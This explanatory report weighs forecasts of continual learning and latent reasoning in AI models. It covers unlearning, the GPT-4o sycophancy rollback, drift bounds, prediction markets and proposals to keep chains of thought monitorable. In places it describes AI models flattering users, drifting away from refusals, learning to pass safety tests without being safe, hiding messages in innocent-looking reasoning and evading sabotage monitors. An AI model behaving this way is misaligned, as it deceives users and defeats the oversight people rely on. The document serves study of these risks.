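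When Fan and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated tasks such as school math, the unlearning weakened. A model with online updates keeps training, so a habit that the developer removed on day 20 could return by day 30 without anyone teaching it again. Compressing a model to save memory can also weaken unlearning. With NPO, a model's score for recalling a book it was meant to forget rose from 2.1 to 30.3 after compression to 4 bits per weight, though compression did not bring back the biology knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge more than erase it.

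One often-quoted figure probably makes unlearning look less effective than it would be for online updates. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Deeb and Roger, in which light retraining on some of the "forgotten" facts recovered more than 88% of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger later corrected an error in one of their four datasets, a list of invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. With the corrected list, retraining recovered nothing, so the unlearning seems to have worked. The original finding still held for the other three datasets, which tested knowledge from pre-training. What a model learns from online updates is more like the birthdays, but the evidence that such knowledge can be unlearned comes from a single artificial dataset.

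Repeated unlearning requests make the problem worse. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that handling requests one after another damages a model more than handling each separately, even when the model forgets equally well. An early removal causes later, related ones to change the weights more. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this by training a separate adapter for each request from the same original model and then merging the adapters. With 50 requests, the result was identical in all three orders tested. This method needs a fixed original model, which a developer no longer has if it updates the shared weights every night.

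### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI has had to withdraw a faulty update from ChatGPT, although the model's weights were fixed between releases. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

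The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

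Rolling back GPT-4o's sycophantic update was fairly simple because the model had learned nothing from its users since the release. OpenAI lost only the improvements in the same update. If the model had retrained every night on users' ratings, it could have become more sycophantic over the weekend, and OpenAI would have had to work out which night's copy was safe to restore. Ratings also hid the fault before launch, so a system that learned from ratings would need another way to detect it. A similar fault in one firm's adapter might go unnoticed for much longer than three days because it would have far fewer users to complain than ChatGPT does.

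### Keeping test results current

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a coding assistant that passed its tests before release might gradually stop refusing dangerous requests. Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, such as testing their own company's security. If the model learns from what satisfies users, it may come to treat every objection as a reason to comply, even without an attacker.

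Testing on a schedule catches such changes late. If a full set of tests takes five days, the results always describe a model that is at least five nightly updates old. Full monthly tests would cover 12 of the year's 365 versions. If 10,000 firms each had their own adapter, there would be 3.65 million versions a year. Checking each version automatically for $5 would cost about $18 million, which a frontier developer could afford, but no developer could have experts examine them all. Testers also can't easily recreate months of real experience before release, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out.

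Developers can also gate each update by running quick tests and rejecting the new weights if they fail. The gate has to compare the new weights with the last fully tested version. If it compares them only with the previous day's weights and allows the refusal rate to fall by 0.1 percentage points each time, the rate can fall by 3 points in a month without any update failing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit of this kind, which it calls a drift bound. The model must stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, and exceeding that distance triggers a new evaluation.

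Choosing how to measure the distance is harder. The total change in the weights is easy to calculate, but a small change in the wrong place can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts is more informative, as long as the model never trains on those prompts. The Initiative warns that a model that learns from its tests might learn to pass them without becoming safe. A developer could prevent this by testing a copy and then discarding it.

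Developers can prevent some harmful updates before the testing stage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that training examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, did the most damage to safety training. Leaving them out preserved much more of the model's safe behaviour, and the model still learned its new tasks competitively. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving the model a little character training each day before redeploying it. Freezing the base model and updating only an adapter gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to, because the adapter can override refusals that the frozen weights would otherwise produce.

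### Poisoning and leaks between users

When a shared model learns from public use, some users may deliberately supply misleading examples, which is called data poisoning. A developer that sells fine-tuning can screen a customer's whole dataset before training begins. With continual learning, an attacker could supply the examples one at a time, and each might look harmless.

Removing the effects of poisoned data after training is unreliable. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. No method removed the effects of every type of poisoning, even when given every poisoned example, which is more than a developer would normally have. The tests covered approximate unlearning, so they aren't evidence against rolling back to a clean copy.

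Models can also memorize training data and reveal it later. If a shared model learned a firm's unpublished prices on Monday, a competitor might be able to extract them on Tuesday. The developer could remove names and figures before training, but those details are often what the firm wanted the model to learn. Giving each firm a separate adapter prevents this kind of leak between firms, but an adapter trained on personnel files could still reveal an employee's salary to a coworker.

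### What the law requires

Laws that regulate "a model" need a way to tell when one model has become another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees no natural boundary between versions of a model that learns continuously. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that some provisions of the EU AI Act and of California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. These thresholds use training computation as a proxy for capability, and the proxy becomes less accurate when a model learns in use. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and then updates it on a billion tokens a night. If every token takes the same amount of computation, a year of updates adds less than 2% to the training total. The model would probably stay on the same side of the threshold all year, however much its behaviour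 changed.

Neither analysis identifies how large an update has to be before the AI Act treats the result as a new model. The computing threshold doesn't answer this, so a forecaster who needs to know can check the Act's provisions on modification and the regulator's current guidance. A developer can reduce its legal risk by releasing updates in numbered batches, each with its own test report, because batches fit rules written for finished products.

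Responsibility for harm is also unclear. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but had the least ability to foresee or test for it. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, or for limits on how developers let their models change. Monitoring every customer's version would raise privacy problems.

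People in the EU can ask companies to erase their personal data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Abdullah X points out that whether a technical method satisfies such a request depends on the context. A developer therefore can't assume that unlearning is enough just because the model stops repeating the data. The backups kept for rollback add to the problem. If a person's data entered the model on night 3 and the request arrives on day 20, 17 nightly copies contain its influence. The replay log may also hold identifiers that the developer has to protect or delete.

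### Which obstacles delay adoption

Unreliable unlearning is a weak reason to expect a long delay. A developer that keeps nightly copies and the training data can return to an earlier copy or replay the training without the unwanted data, and with adapters both take little compute. This is much harder for a shared model that trains on millions of people's conversations, because deletion requests would arrive every day, and removing records scattered through the data means replaying nearly all of the training. The developer could collect the requests and replay once a month, if the law allows that long a wait, or keep personal data out of the shared updates altogether. The risks of poisoning and leaks are further reasons to keep it out.

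Testing is more likely to hold back live updates to a shared flagship model. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and that no launch is really small. Updating ChatGPT's main model every night would require 365 such approvals a year, or a decision to let automatic tests replace them. Weekly batches would fit into that process much more easily, so the need for testing lowers the probability of a yes on the sample question, with its 24-hour limit, far more than it would if the limit were seven days.

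Nightly adapters could meet the 24-hour limit if automatic checks were good enough. Google's adapter service for Gemini suggests that Google, at least, accepts customers changing how its model behaves. Legal uncertainty may delay such a product in Europe, but a question that requires only a public offering could still resolve yes on a US launch. Forecasters should therefore put most of their probability for the 24-hour question on adapters for businesses, and much less on a shared model that learns from everyone.

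## Reading developers' statements and public forecasts

People who work at frontier developers know things about future models that outsiders can only guess, and a few have said when they expect models to keep learning while in use. Forecasting sites also publish probabilities that developers will adopt latent reasoning or online weight updates. It is easy to take these statements and forecasts too seriously, because the insiders rarely define what they are predicting and some of the probabilities come from only one or two people.

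### Predictions about learning in use

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, went further and predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reported both remarks in January 2026 and wrote that they led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic had made an unpublished discovery.

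Amodei gave no date, so nothing that has happened since could prove him wrong. Douglas's forecast was for 2026. According to a February 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, researchers had not yet made continual learning robust enough for frontier models, despite strong incentives to do so. By late November, no frontier developer had announced a leading general-purpose model that changes its weights from use. If Douglas meant weight updates, his forecast could still come true in the year's remaining five weeks or so.

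Douglas may not have meant weight updates, since "continual learning" can be defined more broadly. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also counts memory and revised instructions, so a coding agent that corrects its own instruction file after each job would already qualify. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues instead that a model's understanding has to be in its weights. It gives the example of a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed, and argues that notes in the model's context probably couldn't make up for what it never learned. A model that learns only by keeping excellent notes could therefore prove Douglas right under the first definition but not the second.

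The sceptics' predictions are just as hard to score. Patel wrote in June 2025 that the problem would not be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that it was a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy, also a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, but even three papers could take anywhere from one year to ten.

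An investor asked Ali Behrouz of Google, the lead author of Nested Learning, how far his results went towards continual learning. Behrouz replied that they might be enough, "but I doubt that". The roboticist Chris Paxton called Hope, the model built with the method, far from useful on anything but toy tasks.

### How far to trust a statement

A chief executive speaks to investors, customers and job applicants, and the company benefits if they believe that a known weakness is temporary. Anthropic may well have had promising results when Amodei made his remark, but he might have said much the same without them, which limits what a forecaster can learn from it.

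Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that Anthropic would release a model with online weight updates by the end of 2027. The forecaster then hears the remark, and judges that Amodei would have been 60% likely to make it if such a release was coming and 40% likely if it wasn't. Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

An increase of seven points is reasonable. An increase from 20% to 60% would be justified only if the remark were six times as likely when a release is coming as when one isn't, which is hard to believe of one optimistic sentence.

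Sceptics can have incentives too. Sutskever runs a research company that competes with the large developers, so he benefits if people believe today's methods are missing an important piece. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Behrouz's doubt about his own method and OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it.

"Solved" is the least useful word in these predictions. Researchers could mean that a method works in a paper, that a company sells it, or that a model now learns a job as well as a person does. Those events could easily be years apart. Someone who wants to hold Douglas or anyone else to the strongest of these readings could ask:

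"By 31 December 2027, will an independent test show that a publicly available model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind makes at least 25% fewer errors after a month of work for one organization than the same model given only text notes from that month?"

The comparison with notes matters because existing products use notes. The 25% figure is arbitrary, but it allows the question to be resolved, while "satisfying" leaves the decision to whoever made the prediction.

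### *AI 2027* on latent reasoning

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, contains the most influential dated forecast for latent reasoning. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain gives its models "neuralese recurrence and memory", meaning latent reasoning and long-term memories stored as vectors.

According to AI 2027, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not known to have used latent reasoning in their frontier models when the scenario was published. Its guess is that the performance gain was too small to justify the less efficient training. AI 2027 forecasts that by April 2027 research will have reduced the efficiency loss and increased the gain.

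This is a better forecast than "solved" because people can check its two parts separately. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 avoided most of the training slowdown but scored only slightly better in math. Published research has therefore done more to reduce the slowdown than to improve performance, although developers may have better unpublished results.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attached no probability to the date, and they described other possible outcomes. Models might learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or developers might train the English reasoning to look nice until models could pass messages through innocent text. They also thought the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

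Many later forecasts borrow from the *AI 2027* scenario. Metaculus opened its question ten weeks after the scenario was published and used its phrase "neuralese recurrence". Manifold's question about 2030 takes its wording from a list of predictions in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by co-author Alexander. In August 2025, the Metaculus median was two months later than the scenario's date. Many of the forecasters had probably read *AI 2027*, so the two forecasts don't give each other independent support.

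Developers have said little about when they might adopt latent reasoning. One trader on Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* pointed to a podcast interview with Jack Rae, who led work on reasoning for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. In the trader's summary, Rae didn't want to treat latent reasoning as taboo, liked the capabilities it might bring and expected future progress to make interpretability easier. The trader spent 350 mana, Manifold's play money, on "yes" shares, but by December 2025 the price had fallen to 3%. Rae's willingness to consider the technique was evidence of Google DeepMind's attitude, but not of whether a leading model would use it within the next nine months. Another trader's attempt to reproduce Coconut turned out to be the better guide. That trader found that Coconut saved tokens but made training much more expensive.

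### What public forecasters expected

On Manifold, a share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, so a price of Ṁ0.39 corresponds to a 39% chance. Metaculus combines the date ranges that forecasters submit. Schulz (2025) posed several of the Manifold questions in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* to track whether readable reasoning would last long enough for developers to build safety arguments on it. An older Manifold question on the same subject, *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?*, offers three answers instead of a yes or no.

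| Question | Date of figures | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: best model reasons in latent space by January 2026 | 23 February 2025 | 16 | 18% |
| Manifold: same question | 30 October 2025 | 30 | 13% |
| Manifold: same question | 16 December 2025 | 45 | 3% |
| Manifold: best model reasons in latent space by later dates | 19 April 2026 | 16 | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 |
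| Manifold: at least one leading model uses neuralese | 14 December 2025 | 7 | 38% in January 2027, 54% in January 2028, 66% in January 2029 |
| Manifold: all leading models use neuralese | 15 December 2025 | 2 | 34%, 55% and 62% for the same dates |
| Manifold: how many leading models reason without tokens at the end of 2026 | July 2025 | 1 | None 26%, some 33%, all 41% |
| Manifold: people can't follow a leading model's thinking by the end of 2030 | 1 February 2026 | 22 | 70% |
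| Metaculus: first public release of a model using "neuralese recurrence" | 11 August 2025 | 13 | Median 19 June 2027 |
| Metaculus: same question | 15 November 2025 | 49 | 1 December 2027 |

The Metaculus date moved 165 days later over 96 days, which is more than the passage of time without a release would explain. Either forecasters came to think adoption was further away, or the 36 people who joined were more sceptical than the first 13. In August, the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to September 2028, and forecasters gave about a 10% chance to dates after the start of 2030.

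The forecasts for January 2028 are close across three questions: 57% for the best model, 54% for at least one leading model, and a little over 50% on Metaculus. Yet a model that loops twice would count for the first question and probably not for the second, and the third doesn't define its key term in the title. If traders had studied the rules, the figures should have differed more. Traders seem to be forecasting "neuralese" as a general topic rather than each question's specific criteria, so anyone who uses these numbers has to adjust them for the definition.

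The first question's price also fell too slowly. In February 2025 it was 18%, with 312 days left. If that chance had been spread evenly over those days, the price should have fallen to about 4% by 30 October, with 63 days left, but it was 13%. Probably few traders bothered to correct it because the reward was only a little play money, though they may have had some reason for optimism that autumn.

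### The chance in each year

The figures of April 2026 are cumulative. The 57% for January 2028 includes every case in which adoption came before January 2027. To find the chance of adoption during one year, given that it hasn't happened before, divide the increase by the probability that was left:

chance in year t = (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) / (1 − Fₜ₋₁)

where Fₜ is the cumulative chance by the end of year t. For 2027 this gives

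(57 − 39) / (100 − 39) = 18/61 ≈ 30%

and for 2028

(65 − 57) / (100 − 57) = 8/43 ≈ 19%

The 39% for January 2027 covered only the 257 days left in 2026. At the same pace, the chance over a full year would be about 50%. So the traders' prices imply a yearly chance that falls from about 50% to 30% and then to 19%.

A falling rate would make sense if traders were unsure whether latent reasoning is easy or hard to make worthwhile. If it were easy, developers would probably adopt it early, so each year without adoption would be evidence that it is hard. But training methods improve every year and developers share much of what they learn, which should push the rate up. If the 30% rate had also applied in 2028, the last figure would have been 70% instead of 65%.

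The difference is small enough that it could come from traders' inattention. The market had the same prices and the same 16 traders on 25 March and 19 April, and the total amount traded grew by only about Ṁ100 between those dates. With so little trading, the price for the third date can't support a theory of adoption. The calculation is still useful for checking one's own forecast, because people who write down cumulative percentages often don't notice what they imply for a single year.

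This formula doesn't work for Schulz's two questions because a yes can later revert to a no, so the percentages could fall over time without contradiction.

### Prices that contradict each other

The chance that all leading models use neuralese can't be higher than the chance that at least one does. The forecasts on Schulz's questions broke this rule for four of the five dates below in late October 2025, and for two of them in December.

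| Date | At least one, 31 October | All, 30 October | At least one, 14 December | All, 15 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 28% | 34% | 38% | 34% |
| July 2027 | 46% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| January 2028 | 52% | 59% | 54% | 55% |
| July 2028 | 54% | 66% | 57% | 59% |
| January 2029 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 62% |

In October, a trader could have bought "yes" on whether at least one leading model would use neuralese by January 2028 for 52, and "no" on whether all of them would for 41, a total of 93. The "yes" share would pay 100 if any leading model used neuralese, and the "no" share would pay 100 unless all of them did. At least one share would pay, so the trader would have made at least 7.

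In a market with real money and many participants, someone would take that profit within minutes, and their purchases would correct the prices. Here one person had traded on "all" and three on "at least one". Total trading in each market was a little over Ṁ200, while Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000. The certain profit was also only a few mana, because the first few purchases would have closed the gap.

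Even the December prices that are consistent with the rule look wrong. For January 2027, they imply an 89% chance (34/38) that all leading models use neuralese if any of them does. Frontier developers have different engineers, safety policies and hardware, so one of them would probably move first. The older three-way question had a more believable 33% on "some", but it also implied a 74% chance that at least some leading models would reason without tokens by the end of 2026. That 74% was a single trader's opinion, and the October market had 28% for almost the same date.

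A high percentage can also be for a different question from the one a reader has in mind. In December 2025, six traders put 94% on Manifold's *SOTA AI at EOY 2026 a reasoning model?*, which requires that the model's extra computation leave something interpretable. Any one leading system is enough for a yes, so the 94% would be correct even if most developers had switched to reasoning in vectors.

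### After the Astra report

The prices above all date from before September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, so they don't show how traders reacted to the report. A forecaster should look up the current prices, but can also work out roughly which ones ought to have moved.

Take the question about the best model, whose creator, CDBiddulph, has said that recurrent blocks count. Three things have to be true for Astra to settle it. Astra has to loop, for which an earlier example used 85%. Raschka, who thinks looping very likely, allows that the journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant another one. Astra also has to have been the best reasoning model at some point, and CDBiddulph has to accept the evidence without confirmation from OpenAI. With 80% for the second and 70% for the third,

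0.85 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 48%

This is above the April price of 39%, even without counting any other model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but under CDBiddulph's rules that doesn't undo whatever GPT-6 Astra achieved in September. If OpenAI confirmed the looping, most of the remaining doubt would disappear.

Schulz's "at least one" question should have moved less, because it requires an arbitrary number of passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that looping probably stops helping after some number of passes and that OpenAI has kept Astra below that number. Before September, the two questions had nearly identical prices for January 2027. Those prices should now differ widely, and if they don't, traders still aren't reading the rules.

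The older three-way question will probably resolve first, since it concerns the end of 2026. Unlike Schulz's later wording, it lists the looped model of Geiping and colleagues as an example that would count. The Information reported that Astra resembles that model. If the report is right, the answer should be at least "some", but nothing public shows that all leading models loop.

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a 25% chance on a model with neuralese recurrence being released before 18 September 2026. Astra, which uses looping, came out on 3 September. If Metaculus counts looping as neuralese recurrence, the event happened by a date to which the forecasters had given at most a 25% chance. If it requires long chains of hidden reasoning, the event hasn't happened yet, and their median of December 2027 may still be reasonable.

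Developers may not release their most advanced models, which is a newer complication for forecasters. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a policy, and both continue to release models. If either announced one, forecasts would depend much more on whether a question counts internal use, as Schulz's questions do.

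### Questions about online weight updates

Few people have bet on online weight updates. The closest match is the Manifold prediction market *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, created by the user Samuel Knoche. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. The market's probability was 38% on 6 December 2025 and 36% on 14 December, with three traders. On 9 May 2026 it was 57%, with 12 traders.

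Knoche's rules exclude text memory, retrieval and long context. In January 2026, after noticing that Google already lets customers train Gemini adapters, he asked traders whether a feature that trained a new adapter every day should count. He then added that updates must happen automatically during or after sessions, build on earlier updates and not depend on someone starting a training job. Weekly batches don't count. The price rose by about 20 points over the winter and spring, even though the rules were stricter and no frontier developer had launched such a product.

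One trader may have had a large effect on the price. At some point a user offered to bet Ṁ10,000 on "no" at 50% and complained that nobody was taking the other side. Total trading on the question was only about Ṁ18,000 by May, so a Ṁ10,000 order could hold the price in place for weeks.

Other people's prices are especially hard to interpret here because the wording still has gaps:

- Test-time training appears in the list of methods that count, but a later rule excludes updates that the program discards. A model that learns during a conversation and then resets satisfies one and fails the other.
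- The rules don't say who has to offer the learning version. If an open-weight model reached the top ten, a start-up could add nightly adapter updates and perhaps resolve the question yes without any action by the original developer.
- "During or after user sessions" has no time limit. An update six hours later presumably counts and one seven days later doesn't, but a two-day delay could go either way.

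A companion question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25% with three traders on 25 March 2026. Its title and closing date point to the end of 2026, but the deadline in its text is "before January 1, 2028", evidently copied from the other question. If the text is taken literally, the two questions are identical and should have the same price. Traders are clearly following the title, but if the discrepancy ever affected the resolution, someone holding "yes" shares could cite the text.

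If both titles are right and we ignore the six weeks between the two prices, the conditional chance for 2027 is (57 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 43%. That looks too high, because the rules require a developer to let a leading model's weights change automatically, rather than in the weekly batches that best fit its testing process. A price in the 50s makes more sense if traders expect a start-up to qualify through the gap in the rules on open-weight models, or expect Knoche to apply the rules generously.

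A forecaster could easily close these gaps by asking, "Before 1 January 2028, will the developer of a model that has ranked in LMArena's top 10 offer the public a version whose weights or adapters change automatically within 24 hours of use, with changes that build on earlier ones and persist in later conversations?" The forecaster would also need to specify whether a business pilot with a waiting list counts as an offer to the public, since a cautious developer would probably start with one.

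Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, which stood at 40% with 12 traders on 29 October 2025, is no substitute for a forecast of online weight updates. Its rules require a major conceptual advance in learning from context that is widely accepted by others and used in a publicly available model. A model that handled very long inputs better could qualify even if its weights never changed after release.

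### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | When made | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model reasons in latent space by January 2026: 18% | February 2025 | Almost certainly no |
| Manifold: top open-weight models reason opaquely in 2025: 48% | December 2024 | Probably no |
| Douglas: continual learning "solved" in 2026 | By January 2026 | No announced weight updates in a leading model |
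| *AI 2027*: neuralese becomes worthwhile by April 2027 | April 2025 | Undecided, with looping reported in Astra |
| *Think Fast*: models do 7-minute tasks without written reasoning by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade | June 2026 | Probably both already true |

For the first row, the best evidence is indirect. Under CDBiddulph's rules for the later dates, all of those questions would have resolved yes if a qualifying model had appeared, but they were still open in April 2026. Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* also resolved in January 2026 with a transformer from OpenAI's GPT family as the leader on that math test. That alone doesn't rule out looping, since a looped transformer is still a transformer.

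The usual way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If both Manifold questions resolved no, the 18% forecast would score 0.03 and the 48% forecast 0.23, barely better than a 50% forecast. By July 2025, 24 traders had lowered the second forecast to 29%, which would score 0.08. Two questions are too few to establish a track record.

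The *Think Fast* forecast of no-writing horizons missed in the other direction, and by much more. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fitted its trend to results from 43 benchmarks, far more data than any market here had.

Based on tests in September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is more than the 7 minutes the same researchers had forecast for 2028. An increase from about 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, which would have taken roughly two and a half to four years at the old rate. The last data in the trend were only five months old. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests, which makes the size of the jump uncertain but leaves little doubt that there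 was one.

Astra did much better on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups. A deeper model would explain this, but so could better pre-training. In either case, the previous seven years of steady data showed no sign of the jump. A forecaster who extends a trend in training costs, hidden reasoning or forgetting to 2028 should allow some probability that a single release will advance the trend by several years.

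## Judging proposals to keep reasoning in natural language

Even if latent reasoning becomes cheap and useful, developers could agree not to use it, or a government could forbid it. Proposals so far range from a request to consider monitorability to a ban on whole architectures. How much each should lower the forecast probability of adoption depends on whether it specifies a threshold, whether outsiders can check compliance, whether it covers models used only inside a company, and whether developers would still comply if a rival gained a large advantage by refusing.

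### Recommendations to the industry

Korbak and colleagues make the mildest proposal in their July 2025 paper. They ask developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. On architecture, they say only that developers "might consider" whether to proceed with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and then document the decision if they deploy the model. A developer could therefore adopt latent reasoning after brief consideration and still comply.

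Korbak and colleagues chose soft wording because they thought firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its present form could get in the way of better safety methods. One candidate is process supervision, which trains a model on its reasoning steps as well as its answers. The paper also gives its authors' individual views, so employees who signed it did not commit their companies to anything.

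The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight. The Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer following the recommendation might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

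All else is rarely equal, though, because a developer would adopt latent reasoning only if it made models better or cheaper. Under the brief, other considerations may also override its recommendations. Eight months later OpenAI released Astra, which reportedly loops. Even if it does, nobody can tell whether OpenAI departed from the norm, because Astra still has to write out long reasoning and the brief sets no limit on how much reasoning a model may do without writing it out.

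### What developers have promised

OpenAI's clearest promise is not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Korbak, Carroll and Baker called this an "ongoing commitment" on OpenAI's website in March 2026. They also said that system cards would report how well models can control their own reasoning text, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pachocki traces the training rule back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The company hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

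A model could reason entirely in vectors without breaking this rule. Pachocki also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed", but doesn't say what would trigger that.

OpenAI spends nearly thirty pages of its Astra system card on monitorability but doesn't say which design choices reduced it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report four indicators: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the text helps them do so. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports all four.

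Some OpenAI employees wanted the industry to go further. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper, around the start of October 2026. Balesni says the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring, and they think this is why they were fired. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a joint letter, the three wrote that frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. The firings make a joint commitment somewhat less likely in the near future, because OpenAI lost three people who were working for one.

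### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal would require developers to reveal enough for outsiders to see how their architectures are likely to change, but it would not restrict any architecture.

Each company would work with outside evaluators to publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth, the longest computation without readable output, across its near-frontier models. A model is near-frontier if it is general-purpose and at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. For example, a report in December 2026 would cover an unreleased prototype that matched the best public model of June. Redwood wants prototypes included so that public research can keep up with new designs, and because a company can drop an architecture more easily early in development. Ideally, the report should give the greatest depth among models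 in real use as well as typical figures, because an average could obscure one very deep model.

Redwood thinks evaluators could rely on interviews with employees, without seeing the architecture, if employees also had a way to tell the evaluators when the company was misreporting. This would protect trade secrets, but it would work only if employees felt safe talking to outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

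Depth can miss communication between agents, because one agent can pass part of its key-value cache to another without using text or adding much depth. Redwood therefore asks companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors, caches or unreadable memories. Alongside depth or instead of it, a company could report how its model scores without written reasoning on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Suppose models have usually gained one point without written reasoning for every point gained overall. A new design that gained two points overall and six without written reasoning would stand out, even if the company revealed nothing about its layers.

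Redwood also asks companies to share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months and again when a new design greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design hadn't reduced monitorability, and how it trades monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants each company to disclose roughly what share of its research computing and how many researchers it devotes to these designs. Those figures would be especially useful to forecasters, because research effort should rise well before a release. But Redwood lets each company choose its own limits, so a company could publish a permissive policy.

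OpenAI has since accepted some outside scrutiny. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to some unreleased models. One claim Apollo will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion.

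An assessor with the source code could calculate Astra's depth, but might not be able to publish it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Zvi points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

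### Limiting outcomes or architectures

The LessWrong post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that developers use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice. If a model evaded the monitor, the company could improve its monitoring or go back to a more readable design, so the rule would allow latent reasoning that people had learned to oversee.

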